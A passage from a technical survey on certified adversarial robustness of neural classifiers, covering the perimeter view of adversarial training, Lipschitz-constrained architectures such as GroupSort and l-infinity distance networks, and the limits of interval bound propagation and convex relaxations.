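Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, found a penalty that is exact for every ε. They consider two classes, 0 and 1, and describe a classifier by the set A of inputs that it assigns to class 1. The loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one, and the adversary can move an input by any distance less than ε. An example then counts as wrong if the classifier gets it wrong to begin with, or if the classifier gets it right but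 the other side of the boundary is less than ε away. The two cases cannot overlap, so

robust risk of A = ordinary risk of A + ε Per(A)

where ε Per(A) is the probability of drawing an example of the second kind.

They call Per a nonlocal perimeter. For small ε, the probability that an input lands in a strip along the boundary is roughly proportional to the strip's width times its length, so dividing by ε leaves a length weighted by the density of the data. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over a unit square, and a classifier with a straight boundary of length 1 labels them all correctly. With ε = 0.01, the robust risk is about 2%, because that share of the inputs lies within 0.01 of the boundary. If the correct boundary were instead a winding curve of length 3, the robust risk would be about 6%.

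Adversarial training over all binary classifiers is therefore ERM plus a penalty on the boundary. This holds for any data distribution, including a finite training set, where the penalty is the share of examples that the classifier labels correctly but an adversary could make it mislabel.

Bungert and colleagues use the identity to study the shape of the best robust classifiers. Suppose that A minimises the robust risk. The opening of A is the union of all balls of radius ε that fit inside it, which removes any spikes too thin to hold such a ball. The closing of A adds to A the parts of the outside that are too narrow for such a ball. Neither operation raises the robust risk, and every set between the opening and the closing is also a minimiser. For Euclidean distance, they prove that at least one of these sets has a smooth boundary, meaning that its slope varies continuously. However, a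 jagged set between the opening and the closing has the same robust risk, so minimising that risk does not require a smooth boundary.

The identity also helps explain the effect of a very weak adversary. At ε = 0, all classifiers with the lowest ordinary risk are tied. *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning* (2022) proves, under certain conditions, that as ε shrinks towards zero the robust minimisers converge to a classifier with the smallest weighted perimeter among those tied. Even a tiny ε can therefore favour short boundaries when several classifiers fit the data equally well.

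### From all classifiers to certified training

The identity holds for any decision regions, including those of a neural network, but the results about minimisers assume that every measurable set is available as a decision region. Their proofs take unions, intersections, openings and closings of such sets, and a fixed architecture may be unable to represent the sets this produces. The architecture's best robust network could therefore have a jagged boundary because no network in the family with a smooth boundary fits as well.

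Training also uses the cross-entropy rather than the zero-one loss. The worst-case loss minus the ordinary loss is still a nonnegative penalty, but it depends on how the scores vary within each ball as well as on where the boundary lies. Bungert and colleagues limit their main analysis to the zero-one loss partly because the penalty is harder to interpret for other losses.

A loose bound adds a further term. If an example counts as an error unless the bound proves its class over the whole ball, then

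certified error = ordinary error + ε Per(A) + share of examples that are robust but unproved

The first two terms depend only on the decision regions, but the third can differ between networks that compute the same function, such as the two forms of the ramp. Neither the shape of the boundary nor the smoothness of the function can explain that difference.

These penalties also do not depend on the function's behaviour away from the data. A network can have a slope of 1,000 in a region further than ε from every training input, and its worst-case training loss will be the same as if the function were flat there. The global Lipschitz constant is therefore a poor description of what certified training controls.

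### Networks that are Lipschitz by construction

Some methods fix the smooth class in advance, by building networks whose Lipschitz constant cannot exceed a known value L. Robustness then follows from the margin between the correct logit and the highest wrong one. An ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε can lower the correct logit by at most Lε and raise a wrong logit by at most Lε. The margin shrinks by at most 2Lε, so the prediction cannot change for any

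ε < margin / (2L)

With L = 1 and pixel values between 0 and 1, certifying robustness at ε = 8/255 requires a margin of more than 16/255, or about 0.063. Checking this takes only one ordinary pass through the network. For Euclidean distance, *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) gives the somewhat larger radius margin/(√2 L).

The standard construction makes every layer 1-Lipschitz, because a composition of 1-Lipschitz maps is 1-Lipschitz. For ℓ∞ distances, an affine layer is 1-Lipschitz if the absolute values of each neuron's weights sum to at most 1, and ReLU is already 1-Lipschitz.

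This construction excludes some simple functions. For example, |x| has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and a ReLU network can compute it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). But the output neuron then has two weights of 1, which sum to 2, and halving them to meet the constraint gives only |x|/2. *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) cites a proof that no ReLU network with this constraint can even approximate |x|.

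They trace the problem to the gradient. The slope of |x| is 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero, so the gradient must pass back through all the layers without shrinking. A constrained layer cannot enlarge it, and a ReLU that is off sets its part of the gradient to zero. Anil and colleagues prove a version of this for networks with non-decreasing activation functions and weight matrices of spectral norm at most 1. If the gradient of such a network has length 1 almost everywhere, the network must be linear.

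Their solution is GroupSort, an activation that divides a layer's neurons into groups and sorts the values within each group. Sorting only rearranges the values, so the gradient keeps its size. The version with groups of two, called MaxMin, can compute |x| by sorting the pair (x, −x) into (|x|, −|x|) and keeping the first value. No neuron in this construction has absolute weights that sum to more than 1.

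They then prove that MaxMin networks with constrained ℓ∞ layers can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function on a closed and bounded set. The proof uses two properties of the class. First, it contains the maximum and the minimum of any two of its members, since two networks can be placed side by side and their outputs sorted. Second, it contains a linear function that takes any two given values at any two given points, provided that the values differ by no more than the distance between the points. Universal approximation then follows from a variant of the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, a classical result on approximating continuous functions.

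Anil and colleagues left open whether the same holds when the spectral norm is constrained instead. In their experiments with that constraint, results varied widely between activations. Three-layer networks approximating a cone in 128 dimensions scored 0.51 with ReLU, 0.87 with MaxMin and 1.00, a perfect score, when they sorted entire layers. In 512 dimensions, ReLU fell to 0.46 and MaxMin to 0.72, while full sorting stayed at 1.00. Universal approximation results now exist for other designs too. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) gives such results for certain residual networks, in which layers add to their input.

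### What constrained affine layers cannot represent

Zhang and colleagues prove that standard Lipschitz networks fail on simple ℓ∞ tasks with any 1-Lipschitz activation that acts on each neuron separately. This includes activations such as |z|, which preserve the size of the gradient, so shrinking gradients do not fully explain the weakness of the standard construction.

The proof uses Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1. One example is the OR function, which is 1 if at least one of its d inputs is 1. Any two different input vectors are exactly 1 apart in ℓ∞ distance, so a classifier can have a certified radius of 1/2 around each. One such classifier uses max(x) as the logit for class 1 and 1 − max(x) as the logit for class 0. Both logits are 1-Lipschitz, and the margin is 1 at every Boolean input.

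An averaging argument shows why a standard Lipschitz network cannot come close to this:

1. Start with the all-zero input and switch one of the d inputs to 1. Switching input i changes a neuron in the first layer by at most |wᵢ|. These absolute weights sum to at most 1, so the average change over the d possible switches is at most 1/d.
2. A 1-Lipschitz activation cannot enlarge the change. In later layers, each neuron's absolute weights again sum to at most 1, so the average change in each logit is also at most 1/d.
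3. The difference between the two logits therefore changes by at most 2/d on average, and by no more than that for at least one switch.
4. This difference has to change sign, because the all-zero input belongs to class 0 and the other input to class 1. The margins on the two inputs thus add up to at most 2/d, and one of them is at most 1/d. The certified radius there is at most 1/(2d).

With 16 inputs, this limit is 1/32, slightly below 8/255. With 3,072 inputs, the number of colour values in a CIFAR-10 image, it is less than 0.0002. Zhang and colleagues prove the same limit for every non-constant Boolean function that depends only on how many inputs are 1, each with a suitable dataset. They also show that a standard Lipschitz network approximating max(x) on inputs between 0 and 1 must be wrong by at least 1/2 − 1/(2d) somewhere. The constant function 1/2 is never wrong by more than 1/2,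 so the network can hardly improve on it.

The limit comes from enforcing smoothness layer by layer. Without that constraint, a ReLU network can compute the maximum exactly, since max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b), and the maximum has a Lipschitz constant of 1 whatever the norms of the layers. Zhang and colleagues therefore expect that a better method of bounding the Lipschitz constant could avoid the limit. Which networks can be certified again depends on the method of proof. IBP, for instance, certifies a ReLU network at every input where the layer norms certify it, because when the absolute values of each neuron's weights sum to at most 1, no bound is further than ε from the neuron's value at x.

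GroupSort networks avoid the limit because sorting computes the maximum directly. However, those that sort in groups of two, called MaxMin networks, need to be deep. Zhang and colleagues prove that a MaxMin network with at most log₂ d layers, rounded up, cannot approximate the maximum arbitrarily well, however wide it is. For the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset, the network needs more than ten layers. Representing every Boolean function requires depth proportional to d. Earlier work used at most four layers because deep MaxMin networks are hard to train. At ε = 0.3 on MNIST, a MaxMin network reached 97% natural accuracy but only 2% certified accuracy.

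### Distance neurons and the problem of training them

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons*, replace the usual weighted sum with a distance. Each neuron computes

u(x) = ‖x − w‖∞ + b

which is the largest absolute difference between a coordinate of x and the matching coordinate of w, plus a bias. By the triangle inequality, moving x by ε changes this distance by at most ε. Every such neuron is therefore 1-Lipschitz for all values of w, and so is any network built from them. These ℓ∞-distance networks can also approximate every 1-Lipschitz function. To compute the maximum of the inputs, it is enough to set every coordinate of w to −c and b to −c, for a large enough c. Two layers suffice to represent any Boolean function.

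In theory, restricting the search to this class does not reduce the certified accuracy attainable on a typical training set. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets*, assume that training inputs from different classes are more than 2r apart. They construct a two-layer network in which each hidden neuron measures the distance to one training example. The logit for each class is minus the distance to the nearest example of that class. On a training example, the correct logit is 0 and every other logit is below −2r, so the margin certifies a radius of r. For CIFAR-10, r is 0.106, more than three times the usual ε of 8/255.

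In practice, training did not come close to this solution. The original recipe used a hinge loss that reaches zero only for margins above 80/255. After training on CIFAR-10, 1.62% of the training images had such a margin, and the share was still below 2.5% even after 4,000 passes through the data.

Zhang and colleagues found that one cause was a trick that makes training easier. The gradient of an ℓ∞ distance depends on a single coordinate, so training begins with a smoother ℓp distance and gradually raises p from 8 to 1,000. But a layer of ℓp neurons with d inputs is only guaranteed to be d^(1/p)-Lipschitz. For six layers of width 5,120 at p = 8, the guaranteed constant is about 600, so a large margin early in training does not show that the network is robust. They therefore replaced the loss with one that starts as cross-entropy and gradually becomes a hinge loss that concentrates on correctly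 classified examples. This raised the certified accuracy at ε = 8/255 from 33.30% to 40.06% with the same architecture.

A later design, SortNet, generalises both GroupSort and ℓ∞-distance networks. Each neuron shifts its inputs, applies an activation, sorts the results and takes a weighted sum, where the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1. To avoid sorting during training, Zhang and colleagues choose weights that shrink by a constant factor ρ from each sorted value to the next. They can then keep each value with probability 1 − ρ and take the maximum of those kept, which equals the weighted sum on average.

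The table gives natural accuracy followed by certified accuracy, both in per cent, from a 2022 comparison of SortNet with earlier methods on CIFAR-10. COLT certifies ordinary networks with mixed-integer programming, which is precise but slow.

| Network and method | ε = 2/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, IBP (2021 version) | 66.84 / 52.85 | 48.94 / 34.97 |
| Ordinary network, COLT | 78.4 / 60.5 | 51.7 / 27.5 |
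| ℓ∞-distance network, improved training | 60.61 / 54.12 | 54.30 / 40.06 |
| SortNet | 65.96 / 56.67 | 54.84 / 40.39 |

At the larger ε, the Lipschitz networks had higher natural and certified accuracy than the ordinary networks. At the smaller ε, COLT was well ahead on both, although it took about 100,000 seconds to certify the test set, compared with 8 for SortNet. These results are too old to show which approach leads now, because methods with unsound losses have improved since.

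Randomised smoothing can turn any network into a smooth classifier. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an input and returns the class that the network predicts most often, so the effective hypothesis class consists of blurred versions of the original predictors. The certificate is for Euclidean distance, holds only with high probability, and can require 100,000 noisy copies of a single image. Zhang and colleagues cite proofs that, for inputs of dimension d, smoothing cannot give useful certificates for ℓ∞ radii above the order of 1/√d, which is about 0.018 for CIFAR-10, ignoring the constant factor. Bungert and colleagues show that training on randomly perturbed inputs, unlike adversarial training, amounts to ordinary training on a blurred data distribution, with no perimeter penalty.

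### What is gained when the class is explicit

The clearest advantage of an explicit class is that anyone can check whether a network belongs to it. The architecture alone determines this for an ℓ∞-distance network, and checking a standard Lipschitz network only requires summing absolute weights. An explicit class also makes it possible to prove limits that hold for every training run, such as the limit of 1/(2d).

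Making a robust classifier smooth need not change any of its decisions, provided that the architecture can express the right function. Leino (2023) proves in *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* that any decision boundary a Lipschitz function can produce is also the boundary of a Lipschitz function whose certificates are exact everywhere. The margin of this second function is proportional to the distance from the boundary.

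Piecewise-linear networks, which include those with ReLU or MaxMin activations, cannot always certify every point farther than ε from the boundary in Euclidean distance. The points at distance ε from a corner of the boundary form a curve, but the level curves of such a network consist of straight pieces. Leino considers a corner where d flat faces meet at right angles, and a cube of side ε that touches the corner from outside. If the level curves run parallel to the faces, the certificate fails throughout the cube, but only the points within ε of the corner are vulnerable. They fill 79% of the cube in two dimensions and 0.25% in ten. A larger network can approximate the curve. The ℓ∞ ball has flat faces, so this particular obstacle does not arise for ℓ∞ perturbations.

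An explicit class helps much less in predicting accuracy. The two training recipes for ℓ∞-distance networks searched the same class with the same certificate, yet their certified accuracies differed by almost seven percentage points. The class also contained a network with perfect certified accuracy on the training set, which neither recipe found.

Functions in this class are not guaranteed to generalise either. The two-layer construction works for any labels, including random ones, as long as all the training inputs are more than 2ε apart. A 1-Lipschitz network can then fit random labels and still have a certificate for every training example. Zhang and colleagues prove bounds on the robust test error of ℓ∞-distance networks, but these are small only if the network has large margins on the training data.

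## Third view: the class is what interval bounds can certify

Certified training of ordinary ReLU networks minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss, without limiting smoothness in advance. A robust network with loose bounds can therefore get as high a loss as one that is not robust at all. If only provably robust networks get a low loss, training in effect searches only the certifiable set. Baader and colleagues reason this way in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, and they expect training with a more precise relaxation to yield "a larger effective hypothesis space for the same network architecture".

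For IBP, the usefulness of this view depends on how much the certifiable set leaves out. Two groups of theorems, with some authors in common, seem to conflict on this. One group shows that IBP can certify an approximation of any continuous function, while the other shows that it fails on three points on a line.

### A certifiable approximation of every continuous function

In *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, Baader and colleagues start from any continuous function f on a compact set, meaning one that is closed and bounded, and any error δ > 0. They prove that some ReLU network satisfies the following for every input box B in that set:

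[l + δ, u − δ] ⊆ IBP output on B ⊆ [l − δ, u + δ]

Here l and u are the minimum and maximum of f on B. If B is a single point, this is the classical universal approximation theorem, by which a large enough network can come arbitrarily close to f. In the new theorem, the network's bounds must also be right on every box.

The proof cuts f horizontally into slices of height δ/2 and gives each slice a small network whose output goes from 0 to 1 as f rises through that slice. The full network approximates f by summing these outputs, multiplying the sum by δ/2 and adding the minimum of f. To build the network for one slice, the proof lays a grid over the input space, fine enough that f changes by at most δ/2 between neighbouring grid points. It then adds up bumps, each of which equals 1 on a box of the grid and falls to 0 before the next grid points, and clips the total at 1.

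The bumps have to cover larger boxes as well as single grid cells. If an input box spans two cells and each cell has its own bump, both bumps range from 0 to 1, and the IBP bounds do not capture the fact that one of them is always on. A bump that covers both cells stays at exactly 1.

For an input box on which f ranges from l to u, every slice well below l gets the exact value 1 and every slice well above u gets the exact value 0. The slices in between correctly take values across [0, 1]. Only two slices near l and two near u can have wrong bounds, so the error at each end is at most two slices, or δ.

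Baader and colleagues illustrate this with f(x) = 3x − x³ on [−2, 2], whose range they cut into five slices of height 0.8. On the interval [−1, 1], f ranges over [−2, 2], and IBP returns [−2, 1.2] for the network. The upper bound is one slice too low for f because the network only approximates f, but it is sound for the network.

A bump for m inputs takes a minimum to check 2m conditions, since each coordinate must lie above one edge of the box and below another. A ReLU network can compute the minimum of two numbers with four ReLUs, but IBP bounds this network loosely, returning [−1, 1] when both numbers range over [0, 1]. The construction compensates with steep sides, which push the values so far below zero that a final ReLU removes all the imprecision. For a colour image with 3,072 values, the sides are 16,384 times as steep as a plain descent from 1 to 0 over one grid step.

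Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020), in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, extend the theorem to what they call squashable activations. An activation is squashable if it can be used to build a non-decreasing function that levels off on both sides. The sigmoid is already such a function. ReLU can be used to build one, since ReLU(1 − ReLU(−x)) is 0 up to x = −1, rises to 1 at x = 0 and stays there. When its input is multiplied by a large constant, such a function approximates a step. The difference of two shifted steps marks out an interval, and applying another step to the sum of these differences over all coordinates marks out a box.

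This also makes the bumps smaller. By their count, the original bump needs 10m − 3 ReLUs and theirs needs 4m + 2, or 30,717 and 12,290 for a colour image with m = 3,072. But the number of bumps affects the size of the network far more. Even a grid with two steps per colour value has 2^3072 cells, a number with 925 digits, and both constructions grow exponentially with m.

### From approximate bounds to certificates

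A certificate only has to establish which class wins, so its bounds need not be exact. Wang and colleagues consider a classifier f that separates two classes at the value 0.5, and assume that f gives the same class throughout the ball around each example and never equals 0.5 there. For a finite set of examples, f then stays at least some positive distance δ′ from 0.5 on these balls. Any network whose IBP bounds are within a smaller error δ of f's exact bounds assigns the same classes, and IBP proves its robustness on every example. For instance, if f is either at most 0.4 or at least 0.6 throughout each ball, an error of 0.05 is small enough.

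Baader and colleagues conclude from this that for any trained network that is accurate enough and that an exact verifier can prove robust, there is another network that is just as accurate and just as certifiable with IBP alone. If training fails to find that network, either the architecture was too small or the optimiser failed.

The theorem applies only weakly to the effective hypothesis class because it lets the network grow as large as necessary, whereas the predictor class belongs to one architecture. The theorem therefore describes the certifiable sets of all architectures together, and the set for a given architecture may still be small.

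Wang and colleagues also prove that finding such a network is hard. They consider the problem of computing, to within δ, the output range of a network with inputs in [0, 1]^m and outputs in [0, 1]. For δ ≥ 1/2 the problem is trivial, because [1/2, 1/2] is always close enough. For any smaller δ it is both NP-hard and coNP-hard. The proof of NP-hardness turns a logical formula into a network whose maximum exceeds 1/2 + δ if some assignment makes the formula true, and is at most 1/2 − δ otherwise.

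An efficient method for converting any network into one with nearly exact IBP bounds would solve this problem, since a single IBP pass through the new network would give the range. Unless P = NP, no such method exists. This hardness result limits how fast anyone can, in the worst case, find certifiable networks, but it does not make the certifiable set smaller.

### Functions that no network can bound exactly

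The argument that the set is small starts with the absolute value, |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). For x in [−1, 1], each ReLU ranges over [0, 1], so IBP returns [0, 2]. The true range is [0, 1], because the two ReLUs are never positive at the same time.

*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) proves that no other ReLU network for |x| can avoid the problem altogether. The paper shows that if a network has the same output v at two inputs, IBP's output for some interval strictly between them contains v. A network for |x| outputs 1 at both −1 and 1, so IBP's output for some interval strictly between them contains 1, even though |x| is below 1 throughout that interval.

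The proof works backwards from the output. Suppose the network adds two numbers at the end, and two inputs lead to different pairs with the same sum v. IBP stores only the range of each number. These ranges form a box, and the midpoint of the two pairs lies strictly inside it and also has sum v. Mirman and colleagues then trace a small box around such interior points back through the earlier layers until they reach an input interval that excludes both original inputs. The argument covers feed-forward ReLU networks of any shape, including convolutional and residual ones.

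The published version, *The Fundamental Limits of Neural Networks for Interval Certified Robustness* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2022), summarises the theorem as showing that IBP cannot be precise everywhere for non-invertible functions, which can give the same output for different inputs. Taken literally, this is too broad, because the ramp that falls from 1 to 0 has flat parts and so is non-invertible, yet IBP is exact for its nested form.

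Monotone functions are the exception. In their study of convex relaxations, Baader and colleagues prove that every monotone piecewise-linear function on an interval has a ReLU network with exact IBP bounds. The network adds up clipped steps that all rise or all fall. These steps all reach their minimum at the same end of the input interval, so adding their minima, as IBP does, gives the exact minimum of the sum.

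A continuous function on a line that is not monotone takes some value twice and stays strictly above or below it in between. The theorem of Mirman and colleagues rules out exact bounds in this case. With a single input, the functions that IBP can bound exactly on every interval are therefore precisely the monotone piecewise-linear ones. This class excludes nearly every function that a classifier needs.

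The exclusion almost disappears if a small error is acceptable. For |x| on [−1, 1], slicing works well. Choose N slices of height h = 1/N and compute slice k, for k from 0 to N − 1, as

min(h, ReLU(x − kh) + ReLU(−x − kh))

The slices add up to exactly |x|. On the interval [−c, c], every slice entirely below c ranges over [0, h], and IBP finds this range because of the clipping at h. Every slice above c is exactly 0. Only the slice that contains c can have a loose bound, and its error is at most h/2. Each slice uses three ReLUs, one of them for clipping, so ten slices need thirty ReLUs in two hidden layers. The IBP error is then at most 0.05 on every interval within [−1, 1]. More slices reduce the error further, but never to zero on all intervals.

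In floating-point arithmetic, even exact interval bounds are possible. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) prove in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* that, for any target function rounded to floating-point numbers, some network has interval bounds equal to the rounded function's true minimum and maximum on every box in [−1, 1]^d. The result holds for most common activations. It holds even for the identity, because rounding makes additions and multiplications nonlinear.

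Strictly speaking, then, the impossibility theorem does not apply to the networks that people run. But gradient training probably can't find a construction that computes with rounding errors, because it treats the rounded operations as smooth. The result therefore removes a limit in principle but gives little guidance about what training can find.

### Three points whose regions touch

To get from exact ranges to classification, Mirman and colleagues use three points on a line. The points −2 and 2 are labelled −1, and the point 0 is labelled +1. The classifier must be robust at every radius below 1, so the regions around neighbouring points come arbitrarily close to touching at −1 and 1.

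The function 1 − |x| meets this requirement, but IBP cannot prove that any ReLU network does. A continuous classifier that meets it must output 0 at both −1 and 1. By the theorem on equal outputs, the IBP bounds for some interval strictly between those points then contain 0. That interval lies within one centred on 0 with radius below 1, so IBP cannot prove the classifier's sign on the larger interval either.

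For every network, then, IBP fails at some radius below 1. This is compatible with the approximation theorem, because for every fixed radius ε below 1 there is a network on which IBP succeeds. Two ReLUs are enough:

f(x) = (1 − ε) − ReLU(x − ε) − ReLU(−x − ε)

Within ε of 0, both ReLUs are zero and f is exactly 1 − ε. Within ε of 2, the first ReLU is at least 2 − 2ε, so f is at most −(1 − ε), and the same holds around −2 by symmetry. IBP computes all these bounds. At ε = 0.9, it proves every label with a margin of 0.1. The margin shrinks to zero as ε approaches 1, which is why no single network works for all radii.

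### Alternating points and one hidden layer

In a second theorem by Mirman and colleagues, the regions need not touch. The points lie at 2, 4, 6 and so on, their labels alternate between −1 and +1, and the network must output exactly the label at each point. IBP bounds must also certify the sign of the output within a distance α of each point. For any α up to 1, no network with a single hidden layer of ReLUs can meet both requirements for ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With α = 0.5, this rules out nine or more points, even though the regions are 1 apart.

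The reason is that imprecision builds up towards the ends of the data. A simplified version of the proof for nine points and α = 0.5 runs as follows:

1. The output has to change by 2 between neighbouring points, which are 2 apart. Somewhere in each gap the slope is therefore at least 1 in size, and its sign alternates from gap to gap.
2. Leaving out the outermost gap on each side, six gaps remain, with five turns between them. Each turn changes the slope by at least 2, so the ReLUs that switch in this stretch have slopes whose absolute values sum to at least 10.
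3. A ReLU that switches on as x increases stays on all the way to the right, and one that switches on as x decreases stays on all the way to the left. At one of the two end points, the absolute slopes of the active ReLUs therefore sum to at least 5.
4. In the function itself, these slopes largely cancel. IBP adds up their absolute values instead, so its output interval at that end point has a radius of at least 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. The network's output there is only 1 away from zero.

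ReLUs that switch inside the last region can move the centre of the interval away from zero, but they widen the interval by at least as much. The interval therefore contains zero, and IBP cannot prove the label.

The requirement that every output be exactly 1 in size is essential for small α. For α = 0.25, the theorem rules out thirteen points. Yet if the outputs may grow, one hidden layer can handle any number of points. Consider

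f(x) = 1 − 2 ReLU(x) + 8 ReLU(x − 2) − 24 ReLU(x − 4) + 72 ReLU(x − 6) − …

where each further coefficient is −3 times the one before. At 0, 2, 4 and 6 its values are 1, −3, 9 and −27. Within 0.25 of the point 4, IBP returns [0.5, 11.5], and at every other point it also proves the correct sign with 0.5 to spare. The output now grows as fast as the imprecision. The price is a very uneven classifier, whose output at the thirteenth point is 531,441 times as large as at the first.

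A second hidden layer solves the problem without any such growth. For α = 0.5, give each point c a bump:

ReLU(1 − ReLU(x − c − 0.5) − ReLU(c − 0.5 − x))

The bump is exactly 1 within 0.5 of c and exactly 0 within 0.5 of every other point, and IBP computes both values exactly. Adding the bumps with the signs of their labels gives outputs of exactly +1 and −1. Nine points need 27 ReLUs, and the construction works for any number of points. Interval error does not accumulate, because the outer ReLU sets each bump to zero before the next region begins. The classical approximation theorem needs only a single hidden layer, so depth matters for interval certificates in a way that it does not for accuracy alone.

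### Whether the theorems explain the accuracy lost on images

Mirman and colleagues believe that their results explain why certified training lags behind on real images. They compare a certified accuracy of 60.5% on CIFAR-10 with natural accuracies above 95%. Hwang and colleagues later put the figures at less than 63% and more than 99%. Both comparisons set certified accuracy against natural accuracy. The network with 60.5% certified accuracy, which COLT trained for ε = 2/255, had a natural accuracy of 78.4%, so it lost about 17 percentage points of natural accuracy.

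The three-point theorem cannot account for this loss, because the regions around training images from different classes are far from touching. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured a smallest ℓ∞ distance of 0.212 between CIFAR-10 training images from different classes, while the radii of two balls of radius 8/255 add up to only 0.063. The theorem on alternating points cannot account for the loss either, because it applies only to networks with one hidden layer, and networks for image classification have more.

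The bumps from the one-dimensional example also work for images. Each training image gets its own bump, built from two ReLUs for every colour value and one to combine them, with sides steep enough to reach zero within the gap between classes. Each class's logit is the sum of its images' bumps. Anywhere in the ball around a training image, the correct logit is then at least 1 and all the others are exactly 0, and IBP proves both facts. For the 50,000 training images, this takes about 307 million ReLUs in two hidden layers.

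Such a network is useless on new images, because all its logits are zero far from the training data. But it shows that interval bounds permit perfect certified accuracy on the training set with a network far smaller than the one from the general construction. For new images, the approximation theorem guarantees a certifiable network close to any continuous robust classifier, but gives no realistic limit on the network's size.

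Mirman and colleagues also report an observation that counts against their own explanation. Their theorems do not apply to activations that both fall and rise, such as the absolute value, with which a single neuron computes |x| and IBP bounds it exactly. In preliminary experiments, replacing ReLU with such activations made neither training nor certification easier. If the impossibility of exact bounds were the main cause of the lost accuracy, removing it should have helped. They give no figures for these experiments, so the evidence is thin.

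A more plausible explanation is that tight bounds use up capacity. The two-ReLU network for |x| needs 28 more ReLUs to reduce its IBP error to 0.05, and none of them changes the function on [−1, 1]. A network of fixed size that uses neurons to tighten its bounds has fewer left to fit the data. None of these theorems quantifies this loss of capacity for an architecture that people train, so they leave open whether its certifiable set contains a network much more accurate than the ones training finds.

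## Whether tighter bounds enlarge the certifiable class

IBP is the loosest of the common relaxations, so a tighter one might leave more of a network's capacity for fitting the data. The triangle relaxation of a ReLU lies inside the rectangle that IBP uses, so any network that can be certified with IBP can also be certified with the triangle relaxation. Switching from IBP to the triangle relaxation can therefore only add networks to an architecture's certifiable set. It may not add functions, because each new network might compute a function that some network in the original set already computes.

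Baader and colleagues ask which piecewise-linear functions can be computed by at least one ReLU network on which a given convex relaxation is precise. The network must compute the function exactly, and the relaxation must give exact bounds on every box in the input space. There is always a network that closely approximates the function and has nearly exact IBP bounds, but they point out that its width goes to infinity as the permitted error shrinks to zero.

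### Functions of one input

The table gives their results for functions of a single input. "Open" marks the questions they did not settle.

| Relaxation | Monotone functions | Convex functions | All piecewise-linear functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | yes | no | no |
| DeepPoly | yes | yes | open |
| Triangle | yes | yes | open |
| Multi-neuron | yes | yes | yes |

IBP can handle monotone functions because two ReLUs in sequence make a step with exact bounds. The step is 0 up to x₀, rises in a straight line to β at x₁, and stays there:

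step(x) = β − ReLU(β − β/(x₁ − x₀) · ReLU(x − x₀))

The inner ReLU cuts off values below the lower level and the outer one those above the upper level. With x₀ = 0 and x₁ = β = 1, the formula becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)), which is 1 minus the nested form of the ramp. IBP is exact for every such step because x appears only once and each operation is monotone, so the endpoints of the input interval map to the endpoints of the output range.

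A monotone piecewise linear function is a constant plus one such step for each piece. The step has loose IBP bounds when its ReLUs are in the same layer, as in ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), just as the ramp does when written as a sum.

Bounding convex functions such as |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) exactly requires a relaxation whose bounds are functions of the input. On [−1, 1], IBP gives an upper bound of 2. The triangle relaxation bounds ReLU(x) above by (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) by (1 − x)/2. The x terms cancel when these bounds are added, leaving the exact maximum, 1.

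Baader and colleagues' only general result for functions that are neither monotone nor convex is for multi-neuron relaxations. For the side-by-side step on [−1, 2], the triangle relaxation returns [−1/3, 4/3], because it lets ReLU(x) be too high while ReLU(x − 1) is low. A joint relaxation of the two neurons includes the constraint that their difference lies between 0 and 1, so its bounds are exact. One hidden layer can compute any piecewise-linear function of one input. Relaxing all neurons of that layer jointly gives the convex hull of the function's graph, the smallest convex set that contains it, and therefore the exact range.

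### One encoding or exponentially many

Any convex piecewise-linear function of one input can take the form

h(x) = b + cx + Σᵢ γᵢ ReLU(±(x − xᵢ))

where the xᵢ are the kinks of the function and γᵢ > 0 is the increase in slope at xᵢ. The sign determines whether a ReLU is on to the right of its kink or to the left. Both choices work because ReLU(z) = z + ReLU(−z), so flipping a sign only changes the straight line b + cx. A function with k kinks thus has 2^k encodings of this kind, or 1,024 for ten kinks. Baader and colleagues prove that the triangle relaxation is precise for all of them. Their proof uses the fact that the triangle is the convex hull of a ReLU's graph, and that for convex functions of one input the hulls add up to the hull of the sum.

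DeepPoly-0 is the version of DeepPoly that always uses the lower bound y ≥ 0 for a ReLU that may be on or off. On [−1, 1], |x| can be encoded as −x + 2 ReLU(x). DeepPoly-0 replaces the ReLU with 0, which leaves −x and gives a lower bound of −1, although the true minimum is 0. The triangle relaxation also uses ReLU(x) ≥ x, which gives x as a second lower bound on the output. The larger of −x and x has a minimum of 0, so the triangle relaxation's bound is exact.

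DeepPoly-0 is precise only if setting the uncertain ReLUs to zero leaves no slope at the minimum. For |x|, this requires two ReLUs at the same kink, as in ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). At every other kink, the ReLU must open away from the minimum. If it opens towards the minimum, setting it to zero leaves the steeper of the two lines meeting at the kink, and this line lies below the function on the side nearer the minimum. Baader and colleagues conclude that for every convex function, exactly one network of the form b + Σᵢ γᵢ ReLU(±(x − xᵢ)), with no separate linear term, is precise under DeepPoly-0. DeepPoly-1, which always uses y ≥ x, can express the same functions, since replacing every ReLU(x) with x + ReLU(−x) turns one set of bounds into the other.

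However, all 2^k encodings compute the same function. The triangle relaxation gives tight bounds for more weight settings than DeepPoly-0 does, which may make a good setting easier to find, but these extra encodings add no functions to the class.

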